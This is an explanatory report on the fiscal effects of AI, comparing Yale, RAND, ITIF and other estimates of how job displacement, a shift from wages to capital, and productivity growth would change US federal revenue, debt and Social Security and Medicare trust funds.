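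The government loses two and a half times as much revenue when the lawyer loses her job as when the eight clerks lose theirs. The income tax is progressive, so it takes 26 percent of her salary and less than 8 percent of theirs. Payroll tax takes a smaller share of her salary than of theirs, because more than half of hers is above the Social Security ceiling ($184,500 in 2026). A forecast of white-collar job losses should therefore show a large drop in income tax and a smaller one in payroll tax.

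Whether replacing the clerks raises or lowers revenue depends on which taxes the analyst counts. Revenue rises by $29,000 if the analyst counts only income tax, but falls by $32,000 if the analyst also counts payroll tax.

Revenue rises in the engineer's row even though no income shifts to capital. Dynan and colleagues allow for this by using the top fifth's 25.9 percent tax rate, instead of the 20.6 percent average for all households, when extra income goes only to the top fifth. AI could also narrow pay gaps, for example if it replaced highly skilled workers more readily than others. The Yale results in TaxProf Blog indicate that less inequality would reduce revenue.

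If displaced analysts find new work, even at lower pay, the government's loss can become a gain. Each analyst used to pay about $28,500 in tax. If she earns $70,000 in a new job, she pays $17,300, and the profit from her old job adds $15,000, so the government comes out almost $4,000 ahead. The break-even salary is about $57,000. The gain exists because the economy now has both the old output and her new output, so it disappears if she takes a job that someone else would have filled. It also depends on the tax rate on capital. If the government collected 8 cents per dollar of profit instead of 15, it would lose about $3,200.

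Time out of work also reduces revenue. If the analyst earns nothing for a year, the government loses about $13,500, and it takes three and a half years of her new, lower-paid job to recover that. Price and Suresh conclude that displacement would be a recession-sized shock to revenue even if workers found jobs at similar pay. Dynan and colleagues cite extensive research showing that people who lose their jobs often earn less for years, and an estimate that the long-term losses are larger when technology caused the job loss.

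### ITIF's threshold

In May 2026, ITIF calculated that the labor share would have to fall from 57 to roughly 52 percent in a single year for federal revenue to drop below the previous year's level. The calculation starts with total federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion, including customs duties and corporate tax. If the labor share holds steady, revenue grows with GDP to about $4.9 trillion the next year. ITIF then subtracts 17 cents for every dollar of labor income lost because the labor share falls.

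The result is easy to reproduce. GDP grew by just under 4.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2024, the period ITIF uses, and revenue averages about 17 percent of GDP. With those inputs, a 4.3-point fall in the labor share cancels a year of revenue growth. ITIF lowers the share in whole points, so it stops at five. For ten years of growth, the same method gives a fall of a little over 35 points, which matches ITIF's Year 10 labor share of roughly 21 percent.

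Based on the data ITIF links to, the 17-cent rate appears to be the OECD's average income tax rate for a single worker on average pay. It leaves out payroll tax, so ITIF understates the revenue lost on each dollar of wages. But ITIF also counts no tax on the capital income that replaces the wages, which overstates the loss. Raising the labor rate to 20 cents lowers the threshold from 4.3 points to 3.6. Adding a 10-cent tax on each dollar of new capital income then raises it to 7.2 points, which would leave the labor share just under 50 percent. For the question ITIF asks, its 4.3-point threshold is therefore probably too low.

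That question is whether revenue falls in dollars from one year to the next, but a budget forecaster usually needs to know how far revenue falls below a baseline with a stable labor share. In ITIF's model, a five-point fall in the labor share leaves revenue almost unchanged in dollars. Relative to GDP, revenue drops from 17 to about 16.2 percent, which puts it roughly $250 billion below the baseline. ITIF correctly notes that growth lifts revenue above its starting level again by Year 2, but the 5 percent shortfall against the baseline lasts as long as the labor share stays down.

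These measures diverge in the European model. Bastani and colleagues use "lost revenue" to mean revenue that grows more slowly than value added. In their main scenario, the economy grows by 12 percent, and receipts from labor and capital taxes rise by about 9 percent. The deficit still widens, because spending on public services grows as fast as the economy and therefore faster than tax receipts.

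Inflation is another reason not to rely on the dollar comparison. ITIF's growth rate includes inflation, so revenue that stays flat in dollars buys less each year. If prices rise by 2 percent, ITIF's inputs imply that a fall of only 2.3 points is enough to reduce what the revenue can buy.

ITIF's 52 percent threshold is also specific to its measure of the labor share, which stood at 57 percent in 2023, so it can't be compared with figures from other measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) would put the threshold less than a point away. On the Commerce Department's measure, the threshold would already have been crossed, since pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).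 The worked example is also tied to one measure, so entering 49.6 percent without recalculating the tax rates would produce a revenue loss of about $240 billion when nothing in the economy had changed.

### Common errors

CBO's baseline already includes about 1 percent of extra GDP from AI by 2036, so it is easy to count that growth twice. An analyst who counts that 1 percent toward the 3.3 percent needed to break even will wrongly conclude that GDP has to rise only another 2.3 percent. An analyst also double counts by adding an estimate of AI's total effect on growth to CBO's forecast without first subtracting the 0.1 percentage points a year that CBO already assumes.

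An analyst can also count the shift to capital twice. Suppose GDP rises by 5 percent and owners receive all of the increase. The labor share falls to 54.3 percent, although nobody's pay has dropped. Taxed at 10 cents on the dollar, the $1.6 trillion of new income raises revenue by $160 billion. Subtracting a further loss for the lower labor share would double-count the shift, because the 10-cent rate already reflects that the income went to owners. Using the economy-wide average of 15.7 cents would overstate the gain, at $251 billion.

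Average tax rates can also misstate the revenue lost from labor income. Transformer says that if unemployment reached 20 percent, employment revenues could fall by around a fifth. Unemployment is already above 4 percent, so employment would fall by about 16 percent. If the people who lost their jobs had earned half the average wage, total pay would fall by about 8 percent, and income tax by less than that because the lost pay was in low brackets. If they were mostly well-paid professionals, revenue could fall by much more than a fifth. Pay cuts require a different rate because the lost dollars come from the worker's highest tax bracket. When the analyst's salary falls from $100,000 to $70,000, the government loses 37 cents for each dollar of pay she loses, compared with the average of 28 cents per dollar it collected on her old salary.

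The formula compares two points in time and does not show revenue in the years between them. At 2026 GDP, a five-point fall in the labor share costs about $880 billion over ten years if it is spread evenly over the decade, and about $1.4 trillion if it all happens in the first three years. Losses in the early years are larger if growth arrives late. For example, if the labor share is five points lower by year three and the 3.3 percent of extra GDP builds evenly over ten years, revenue is about $110 billion below the baseline in year three and back to the baseline in year ten.

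Delays in taxing capital can turn a revenue gain into a loss. In the shift to capital scenario, revenue ends up 1.8 percent above the baseline if owners pay the 10 cents of tax on each extra dollar of capital income in the year they earn it. If they postpone all of that tax until after the projection ends, revenue ends up 2.7 percent below the baseline.

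## What published models find for federal revenue

Two research groups published detailed estimates in 2026 of how AI would affect federal revenue under current law, and they reached opposite conclusions. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale concluded in July that rapid AI growth would raise revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030. Carter Price and Akshaya Suresh of RAND concluded in August that AI that replaces workers would reduce revenue, and that tax on the extra profits would not make up the loss. Most of the disagreement comes from how much the economy grows while workers are losing income. The groups' estimates of the revenue lost when income shifts from wages to profits are probably closer than their overall results suggest.

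### Yale: growth raises revenue, but by half as much

Iselin and Nunn modeled a slow and a rapid scenario for AI growth. Axios reports that revenue in 2030 hardly changes in the slow scenario. In the rapid scenario, the labor share falls and GDP grows 3.3 percent a year, which matches the surveyed economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress. Revenue in that scenario is as much as 3.3 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 baseline, according to the excerpts in TaxProf Blog. The gain would be roughly twice as large if income shares stayed at their 2026 levels.

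These figures are consistent. A gain of $216 billion that equals 3.3 percent implies baseline revenue of about $6.5 trillion in 2030. If GDP grows 3.3 percent a year for four years instead of CBO's 1.8 percent, it ends up about 6 percent, or roughly $2.2 trillion, larger. A proportional rise in revenue would be about $390 billion. Doubling the Yale gain gives about $430 billion, which is somewhat higher, as expected, because faster pay growth pushes more pay into higher tax brackets. With the shift to capital, the government collects less than 10 cents of each extra dollar of GDP, compared with an average of almost 18 cents per dollar of baseline GDP.

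The $216 billion loss, about 0.55 percent of GDP in the rapid scenario, also gives a rough idea of how far the labor share has to fall. If the government collects 10 cents less on a dollar of capital income than on a dollar of labor income, as in the worked example, the labor share must fall about 5.5 percentage points in four years to produce that loss. If the difference is 15 cents, a fall of 3.6 points is enough. Either decline would be at least twice as fast as the average since 2000 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure.

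A commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) considers faster productivity growth without a shift in income from wages to capital. With an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year, about what the technology boom delivered from 1995 through 2005, revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP. The 2036 increase is about 10 percent more revenue from an economy about 10 percent larger, so the calculation in effect taxes the new income like the old.

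Yale's finding that the shift from wages to capital halves the revenue gain depends on one particular combination of growth and a falling labor share, so it would be a mistake to cut the $834 billion in half on that basis. If growth were slower and the labor share fell just as far, the shift could cancel the entire gain.

#### How a shift in income changes the tax on each return

The Budget Lab has its own open-source microsimulation model, Tax-Simulator. According to the Congressional Research Service report *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models*, such models typically draw their sample of taxpayers from a 2015 IRS file, which modelers supplement and adjust to represent later years.

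Suppose the sample includes a single nurse with an $80,000 salary and a single investor with $80,000 in dividends. The scenario moves $4,000 from her pay to her employer's profit. Under 2026 law, her income tax falls by $880 and payroll tax by $612. The employer owes $840 in corporate tax on the $4,000. If it pays the remaining $3,160 to the investor, he owes $474, and the government has lost $178 in all. If the company keeps the money and he doesn't sell his shares, the government has lost $652. (This ignores the employer's saving on its half of the payroll tax.)

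An estimate for 2030 depends heavily on how much of the income from AI the owners will have realized by then. A sample that began with 2015 returns is a weak basis for predicting this, because it contains few people like the founders and early employees of today's AI companies.

The model also needs an assumption about how wages are spread across workers, since more unequal wages bring in more tax. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* likewise concludes that income moving to the top of the distribution would improve the budget outlook if policies did not change. This is consistent with Yale's warning about capital, even though people at the top own most of the capital, because a $1 million bonus produces tax that year while a $1 million rise in the value of someone's shares does not. A revenue estimate therefore needs to specify what kind of income the rich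 will gain.

The Yale study is a good basis for adjusting a baseline because it starts from CBO's baseline and separates the effect of growth from the effect of the shift from wages to capital. The $216 billion estimate is less certain than the finding that the shift affects revenue, because it depends on GDP growing almost twice as fast as CBO expects. It is also smaller than the $245 billion by which tariff revenue missed CBO's projection in fiscal 2026. Iselin told Axios that, without major changes in how the US taxes capital income, the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

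### RAND: who is rehired, and who gets the savings

Price and Suresh start from job losses rather than a growth rate. Their four scenarios vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or about what their systems cost to run. They apply the framework to a hypothetical economy in which AI does all human work, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

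In a RAND brief published in November, Price, Monique Martineau and Jeffrey Wenger estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. The estimates of income, payroll and corporate taxes come from RAND's new set of federal budget models, which Wenger co-directs and introduced in a RAND podcast.

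Suppose AI displaces workers who together earn a tenth of all wages. Based on CBO's 2026 projection, they earn about $1.34 trillion, and they and their employers pay about $366 billion in tax on that pay. The table shows the change in annual revenue once the displaced workers have either found similar jobs or stopped looking.

| | AI sold at monopoly prices | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workers find jobs at similar pay | $200 to $300 billion higher | Unchanged, or about $40 billion lower |
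| Workers find no new jobs | $70 to $165 billion lower | $366 to $406 billion lower |

*These are illustrative calculations for Price and Suresh's four scenarios, not RAND's own estimates. At monopoly prices, all the displaced pay becomes profit, on which the government collects 15 to 22 cents per dollar. At cost, none of it does, and the larger losses assume that competition also reduces existing corporate tax receipts by a tenth.*

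Revenue differs by $366 billion in either column depending on the answer to RAND's first question, about new jobs, and by $200 billion or more depending on the answer to the second, about prices. The worst combination reduces federal revenue by about 7 percent, or 1.3 percent of GDP. Even this is a mild case, because it assumes that the displaced workers' pay was taxed at the average rate. If it had been taxed at 35 percent, like the pay of the lawyer earning $400,000 in the previous section, the loss of labor taxes would be about $467 billion.

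RAND's 10 percent also refers to workers, and a tenth of workers can earn much more than a tenth of wages. If they were paid twice the average, they would earn a fifth of all wages. The 10 to 15 percent in the brief refers to hours. A forecaster has to convert either figure into dollars of pay before comparing it with a change in the labor share.

#### Even successful rehiring has a cost

The top row of the table describes revenue after people are back at work, so it is consistent with RAND's finding that the shock would resemble a recession even if workers found similar jobs. If all of the 10 percent lost their jobs in the same year and spent an average of six months out of work, labor taxes would fall by about $183 billion that year. RAND also points out that most households pay for their spending out of wages. When these households cut back, other businesses lose sales, and federal and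 state revenue falls further.

The same displacement would reduce federal revenue much less if it were spread over 15 years. Each year, 0.7 to 1 percent of hours would disappear. If everyone affected still took six months to find similar work, the loss would be about $12 to $18 billion a year at 2026 levels. The recession comparison therefore applies to a sudden wave of layoffs, which the brief's 15-year estimate doesn't by itself imply.

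#### Replacing every worker

The case in which AI does all human work sets an outer limit on the revenue loss. If the entire $13.4 trillion of wages became profit and the government collected 15 cents on each dollar, it would lose about $1.6 trillion a year, or 29 percent of projected 2026 revenue. At 22 cents, it would lose about $700 billion. If AI were sold at cost and nobody earned anything else, all $3.66 trillion of labor taxes would disappear, along with much of the corporate tax.

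Those figures are unsuitable for a ten-year projection. In an economy without wages, people would need another way to pay for what the machines produce, and Price and Suresh recommend planning income support in case workers find no new jobs. Still, the problem remains in the extreme case, even with profits as large as they can be, because the government would be replacing a 27-cent tax with a smaller one.

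### Would the corporate tax rate have to double?

Price and Suresh say corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor. Whether they are right depends on which workers lose their jobs and which taxes on profit one counts. The next table shows the corporate tax rate at which a dollar of profit would yield as much revenue as the dollar of pay it replaced.

| Pay that becomes profit | Tax per dollar of pay | Matching rate, corporate tax alone | Matching rate, with a 9% tax on owners' gains |
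|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's $50,000 salary | 23 cents | 23% | 15% |
| An analyst's $100,000 salary | 28 cents | 28% | 21% |
| A lawyer's $400,000 salary | 35 cents | 35% | 28% |
| The last dollar of a top earner's pay | 41 cents | 41% | 35% |

*Calculated from 2026 tax law for single people. The 9 percent is Dynan and colleagues' estimate of the effective tax on owners' gains. The matching rates assume that companies have no deductions to set against the new profit.*

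The current corporate rate is 21 percent, and doubling it would roughly match the tax on the highest-paid work if shareholders paid nothing. For the analyst, a 9 percent tax on shareholders' gains would already make the tax on profit equal to the tax on wages. But companies have deductions, and CBO projects corporate receipts of only about 11 percent of domestic profits in 2026. If AI profits were taxed at that rate, doubling the corporate tax would bring in about 22 cents per dollar of profit, close to the average of 20 cents per dollar of labor income. RAND's "roughly doubled" is therefore reasonable for corporate tax alone, but too high for excess profit that goes to taxable shareholders.

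A higher rate would do nothing for revenue if AI were sold at cost, since there would be little new profit to tax.

### How cheap AI can reduce revenue

The price of AI matters for revenue because the government taxes income in dollars. An accounting firm might charge $1,000 for a job, pay $700 in wages and $200 for rent and supplies, and keep $100 as profit. If the government taxes wages at 27% and profit at 21%, it collects $210.

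Now AI does the accountants' work for $50 in computing costs. If one company controls the AI and customers still pay $1,000, total profit rises to $750, and the corporate tax on it is about $158. If many firms can buy the AI at cost, competition lowers the price to perhaps $260, which covers rent, supplies, computing and a $10 profit. The government then collects about $2, even though the amount of accounting work done is the same.

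Customers now have $740 more to spend on other things, but that spending won't necessarily replace the lost tax. The accountants have lost $700 and the firm's owners $90, while the companies that run the AI have gained $50, so together they have $740 less. If they cut their spending by that amount, they offset what customers add, and businesses elsewhere sell no more than before. Total income in the economy is $740 lower in dollars, even though people as a group can buy just as much.

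The lost tax revenue returns only if total spending recovers, for instance because the accountants find other jobs. Falling prices therefore threaten revenue less when displaced workers are rehired, as the earlier table shows. This is also why Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal tools to stabilize total spending if AI causes a broad fall in prices. They urge caution because fiscal measures could add to the debt.

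Cheap AI could reduce revenue by slowing inflation, even if prices never fell overall. If it kept inflation one percentage point below the projected rate for four years, GDP in dollars would end up about 4 percent lower than projected. Revenue in 2030 would be about $260 billion lower, more than the entire Yale gain. Corporate tax might fall by more than 4 percent, because companies would deduct the same dollar amounts of interest and past losses from smaller sales.

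The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation, so if accounting and software became cheaper, it would probably resist a fall in the overall price level. It could cut interest rates and let other prices rise faster. Cheaper computers did not prevent inflation elsewhere in the economy. Forecasters should therefore distinguish a fall in the price of AI-produced services from a fall in total dollar spending, which would reduce revenue across the board. Strong competition would probably make the services cheaper, but total spending would fall only if policymakers also failed to offset the decline.

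Federal revenue can fall much less as a share of GDP than it does in dollars. If $1.34 trillion of pay disappears and prices fall by the same total amount, revenue drops by $366 billion, or 6.5 percent. But GDP also drops, from $32 trillion to about $30.7 trillion, so revenue only falls from 17.5 to 17.1 percent of GDP. The government still has 6.5 percent fewer dollars to meet obligations that are mostly already fixed in dollars, such as interest on its existing debt.

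### Why Yale finds a gain and RAND a loss

Changing a few assumptions, one after another, turns Yale's result into one like RAND's. The table does this for 2030, using the 5.5-point fall in the labor share calculated above, or about a tenth of labor income. RAND's transition is close to that size if the displaced workers have average pay.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Source | Change from CBO's baseline | Share of baseline revenue |
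|---|---|---|---|
| GDP grows 3.3% a year, income shares stay at 2026 levels | Yale | About +$430 billion | +6.6% |
| GDP grows 3.3% a year, labor share falls | Yale | +$216 billion | +3.3% |
| GDP grows 2.5% a year, labor share falls as far | Calculated | About −$10 billion | Close to zero |
| GDP grows 1.8% a year, labor share falls as far | Calculated | About −$200 billion | −3.1% |
| Same loss of pay, but no new profit because AI is sold at cost | Calculated | About −$410 billion | −6.2% |

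*The calculated rows use tax rates of 20 cents per dollar of labor income and 10 cents per dollar of capital income. The last two rows resemble RAND's scenarios in which displaced workers find no new jobs.*

Economic growth explains more of the difference between the revenue estimates than any other factor. With the same shift to capital, revenue is 3.3 percent above the baseline if the economy grows 3.3 percent a year and 3.1 percent below it if the economy grows only as fast as CBO expects. If the labor share falls this quickly and the economy grows about 2.5 percent a year, which is the economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 in the survey by Karger and colleagues, revenue in 2030 should be roughly equal to the baseline.

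Growth and reemployment are closely related, so they are not two independent reasons for the disagreement. Replacing an accountant with AI raises output only if she then produces something else or the AI also does work that nobody was doing before. RAND's scenarios with no new jobs therefore have little growth unless AI itself adds a great deal of output. The rapid growth in Yale's model would be hard to reach with a tenth of the workforce idle, although sufficiently capable AI could make it possible.

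The effect on revenue also depends on how much AI saves. If software does $100,000 of work for $90,000, a company has reason to replace the worker, but the economy gains only $10,000 in saved resources. If the software costs $5,000, the gain is $95,000. Mediocre AI that is just cheap enough to replace people could cause the wage losses in RAND's model without the growth in Yale's, while very capable AI is more likely to cause both.

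The time frame also explains some of the difference. If the displacement in RAND's brief happened evenly over 15 years, only 2.7 to 4 percent of hours would be gone by 2030. At average pay, the lost labor tax on those hours would be about $110 to $170 billion, even if nobody found new work and before counting any tax on the profits. That is less than the $216 billion lost to the shift to capital in Yale's rapid scenario, so by this measure Yale's study has the faster shift, despite its optimistic headline.

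Yale and RAND use different baselines. Yale measures revenue against CBO's baseline, which already includes ordinary growth and a small boost from AI. RAND's framework isolates the effect of AI taking over people's work, so its natural comparison is the same economy with those people still employed. Growth from AI could therefore raise revenue above CBO's baseline but still leave it lower than if the displaced workers had kept earning.

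Every row of the table except the first also assumes a fast fall in the labor share, and ITIF considers a dramatic and lasting fall highly unlikely. Even with that fall, revenue would grow in dollars. Baseline revenue rises from $5.6 trillion in 2026 to about $6.5 trillion in 2030, so 2030 revenue in the worst row would be about $6.1 trillion.

For a projection to 2030, Yale's method is the better starting point because it allows for growth and measures the result against an official baseline. RAND's scenarios are better for testing how bad the outcome could be, especially if AI is cheap and unemployment lasts, a combination that a scenario defined by rapid growth leaves out. A projection that uses both should treat growth, displacement and prices as separate assumptions, because adding RAND's loss to Yale's gain would count much of the shift from wages to capital twice.

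## From revenue to deficits, debt and trust funds

Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean less borrowing. Yale's gain of $216 billion in 2030 is about 9 percent of the average annual deficit that CBO projects for 2027 through 2036. The $834 billion that Reason expects in 2036 from an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would cover about a fifth of that year's deficit, which Reason puts at $4.4 trillion under current policies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the only way out of debt is to grow out of it. The Council on Foreign Relations examines this claim in its podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* For AI to make that possible, it would have to raise revenue by much more than it raises spending and interest.

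Forecasters usually measure federal debt as a share of GDP. That share depends on growth, interest rates and the gap between revenue and spending. Suppose debt and GDP are both $100. Over the next year GDP grows 4 percent, interest on the debt averages 3.5 percent, and the government spends $2.60 more than it collects, not counting interest. Debt reaches $106.10 and GDP reaches $104, so debt is 102 percent of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, debt is 101 percent of GDP. If AI also raises the interest rate on all the debt by one percentage point, the ratio returns to 102 percent. In practice the government pays higher rates only on new borrowing and on old debt as it refinances, so faster growth lowers the ratio sooner than higher rates raise it.

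Spending can cancel a revenue gain in the same way. A government that collects $17.50 and spends $23.50 for every $100 of GDP has a deficit of 6 percent of GDP. If GDP, revenue and spending all grow by an extra 5 percent, the deficit is larger in dollars but still 6 percent of GDP.

Cheap AI could raise the ratio of debt to GDP without any new borrowing. If the price declines that Price and Suresh warn of left nominal GDP 4 percent below its projected level, the government would still owe the same amount, so debt would rise from 101 to 105 percent of GDP, even before any loss of revenue.

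### Debt after 30 years

Dynan and colleagues extended their four scenarios over three decades, starting from CBO's projection that debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In all four scenarios, debt ends up lower than CBO projects but higher than it is today.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt relative to baseline, 2056 | Debt, share of GDP, 2056 |
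|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's projection | None | – | – | 175% |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | −39 points | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | Top fifth, as pay and capital income | −49 points | 126% |
| Unequal gains, 2% fewer workers | 0.5 points | Top fifth, as pay and capital income | −49 points | 126% |
| Gains to capital, 6% fewer workers | 1 point | Owners in the top fifth | −49 points | 126% |
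| Same growth, but not only to capital | 1 point | Top fifth, as pay and capital income | −94 points | 81% |

*The last row is a variant of the fourth scenario. The final column subtracts each reduction from CBO's 175 percent.*

When everyone shares the gains, about 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy even after higher interest costs. Only 2 come from revenue, which is just 0.14 percentage points higher as a share of GDP. Revenue in dollars grows slightly more than GDP, which is 16 percent larger after 30 years, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. This extra revenue lowers the debt ratio mainly because the government doesn't spend it.

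Part of the lag in spending is written into law. Social Security bases a new retiree's benefit partly on average wages, but after that the benefit rises only with prices. If wages grow half a percentage point faster every year for 20 years, people who retire at the end of that period start with benefits about 10 percent higher than otherwise, while people who retired at the beginning get nothing extra.

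The rest comes largely from forecasting conventions. Dynan and colleagues assume that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, will grow with inflation for a decade and then gradually return to growing with GDP. Under that assumption, it falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056. In CBO's own analysis of faster growth, it falls to 4.0 percent. CBO also leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, however fast the economy grows.

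Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress hasn't behaved this way in the past. Revenue and nondefense discretionary spending have shown no trend relative to GDP in six decades, and defense spending has shown none in three. If noninterest spending kept the same share of GDP as in CBO's projection, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. If Congress also cut taxes to keep revenue from rising as a share of GDP, about 7 would remain. Some of the lag would probably persist, since Congress would have to vote to make the Social Security formula more generous.

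Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. Unchanged policy is therefore a reasonable assumption for a projection of a few years, but a much weaker one over 30 years, particularly in scenarios where most people's incomes don't rise.

Interest rates affect debt less than spending does. Following CBO, Dynan and colleagues assume that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth. If rates didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower after 30 years. Foreign demand for American assets could hold rates down, while years of borrowing to build data centers and power plants could push them up.

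#### Why twice the growth reduces debt by the same amount

Debt falls further when the extra income goes only to the top fifth, because that group pays a higher average tax rate. The two scenarios with unequal gains have the same result because Dynan and colleagues assume that longer hours or better skills make up for the lost jobs. They note that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP. They also leave out the extra benefits that people without jobs would claim.

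In the fourth scenario, GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, about double the gain in the others. Taxing the additional income at the top fifth's average rate of 25.9 percent would reduce debt by 94 percentage points and leave it below today's level. At the 15 percent rate for capital income, the reduction would be 49 points.

A rough calculation shows how a gap in tax rates can add so much debt. By year 30 the additional income is about a quarter of GDP, and taxing it at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent costs the government 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The annual loss starts near zero and grows, adding about 45 percent of GDP to the debt over three decades if the interest rate is close to the growth rate.

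The calculation leaves out the tax lost when displaced workers' pay turns into profit, but this loss is relatively small. If 6 percent of workers, all earning average pay, gradually lose their jobs over the 30 years, and the government collects 12 cents less on each dollar of pay that becomes profit, debt would be about 4 points higher. Most of the added debt in this scenario comes from new income that is never paid as wages.

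### What a productivity boom does to the deficit by 2036

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) covers a shorter period and a larger shock. It models a conventional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one centered on health, and a combination of all three. The conventional boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the improvement in 2036 at $2.2 trillion.

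According to *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix* (Pringle, 2026), five side effects of AI could cancel between half and two-thirds of this improvement. People would live longer and collect benefits for more years, fewer people would work, income would move from wages to capital, interest rates would rise, and an arms race would increase defense spending. The deficit would then be around 4.4 to 5.1 percent of GDP, smaller than today's but still large.

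The table gives a rough idea of how the offsets compare, using the assumptions that Bove reports where there are any.

| Offset | Assumption | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from wages to capital | Labor share falls 5 points | $230 billion |
| Fewer workers | 6 million fewer people working | $135 billion in lost labor taxes |
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age | $127 billion |
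| Higher interest rates | Published estimate for 2036 | $60 billion |
| Defense | More than $350 billion over a decade | $35 billion |

*Only the interest and defense figures rest on Harris and colleagues' dollar estimates. The shift to capital applies the 10-cent gap in tax rates from the worked example to CBO's projected GDP for 2036. The costs of fewer workers and longer lives are at current pay and benefit levels, with $42,400 in benefits per retiree.*

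On these assumptions, the shift to capital is the largest single offset, but it cancels only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion. With a 15-cent gap, it would cost about $350 billion. The five offsets total less than $600 billion, well short of the $1.1 trillion or more that Harris and colleagues expect to be lost. Ten years of rising pay and benefits would account for some of the difference, as would payments to displaced workers and their lost output. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so the lost output could be a large part of the difference.

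The $60 billion interest estimate looks low, since it is less than 0.2 percent of publicly held debt, which is already about $32 trillion. If interest rates rose as much as productivity growth, as CBO assumes, the cost would be several times larger once the government had refinanced its debt. The estimate may cover only the increase beyond what any productivity boom would cause.

AI's effect on health spending could raise or lower the deficit. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) simulated how AI might change death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. Depending on the combination of these changes, spending on programs for older people in the simulations raised the annual deficit in 2044 by up to 1.63 percent of GDP or lowered it by up to 0.82 percent. Medicare saves money when AI makes hospital billing cheaper, but catching a fatal infection early adds years of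 Medicare and Social Security benefits.

### The cost of supporting displaced workers

In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale published a simpler model of debt that varied how many people AI leaves without work and how much the government pays them. Labor productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years in each AI scenario. Axios reports these results:

| Scenario | Debt in 2035, share of GDP |
|---|---|
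| No AI productivity surge | 118% |
| Surge, full employment | 100.3% |
| Surge, fewer people in the labor force, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108% |
| Surge, fewer people in the labor force, about $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112% |

With full employment, the deficit falls to 3.7 percent of GDP in 2035, compared with 6.2 percent without the surge. The lower payment matches what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher payment matches what it spends per retiree.

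People leaving the labor force adds more to debt than the payments that support them. Debt is stable in the scenario where nearly everyone keeps working and few people need support. When people leave the labor force, debt is about 8 points higher even with payments of only $5,500, and eliminating those payments would reduce it by less than one point. The more generous payments add another 4 points, or about $1.8 trillion, which would support roughly 5 million people for ten years. Angelo reports that the government would have to forgo supporting displaced workers to stop debt from growing faster than the economy, but these estimates don't quite support that conclusion.

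These results are probably too favorable, because growth could also raise interest rates and shift income to lightly taxed capital. Angelo reports both caveats from the Yale study. Even so, debt is lower in every AI scenario than without the surge, so generous support for 5 million people would use only part of the gain.

Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Helping only people who find new jobs would cost much less, but it can still turn the government's gain from an individual worker's job change into a loss. They describe a lapsed federal program for older workers who lost their jobs to trade, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. In the earlier example, an analyst's pay falls from $100,000 to $70,000,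 and the government gains almost $4,000 a year because it also taxes the profit from her old job. If it paid her half of the lost wages, or $15,000 a year, it would lose $11,000 a year until the payments ended.

### Trust funds that depend on wages

Social Security and the hospital part of Medicare can run short of money even when total federal revenue rises. Both pay benefits from trust funds, accounts that receive most of their income from the payroll tax and hold any surplus in Treasury securities. When a fund's reserves run out, it can pay only as much as it takes in. Higher corporate tax revenue doesn't help these funds, because it goes to the government's general fund.

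Social Security's reserves are already shrinking. The program took in $1,449 billion in 2025, spent $1,609 billion, and ended the year with $2,561 billion in reserves, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). The next table shows when the funds are due to run out and how a smaller wage base would affect the benefits they could then pay.

| Fund | Reserves run out | Benefits payable at that point | Payable if taxable pay is 8% lower |
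|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, retirement and survivors | 2032 | 78% | 72% |
| Social Security, including disability | 2034 | 83% | 77% |
| Medicare hospital insurance | 2033 | 89% | 83% |

*The Social Security projections come from CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) and the Medicare projection from The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). The last column is calculated on the assumption that payroll tax supplies 95 percent of Social Security's income and 90 percent of the Medicare fund's.*

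The 2034 date assumes that Congress lets the retirement fund use the disability fund's money. The disability fund is much smaller and should remain solvent at least through 2100, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of the 2026 Social Security and Medicare Trustees Reports*. Widespread displacement could change that, because some people who can't find work would apply for disability benefits.

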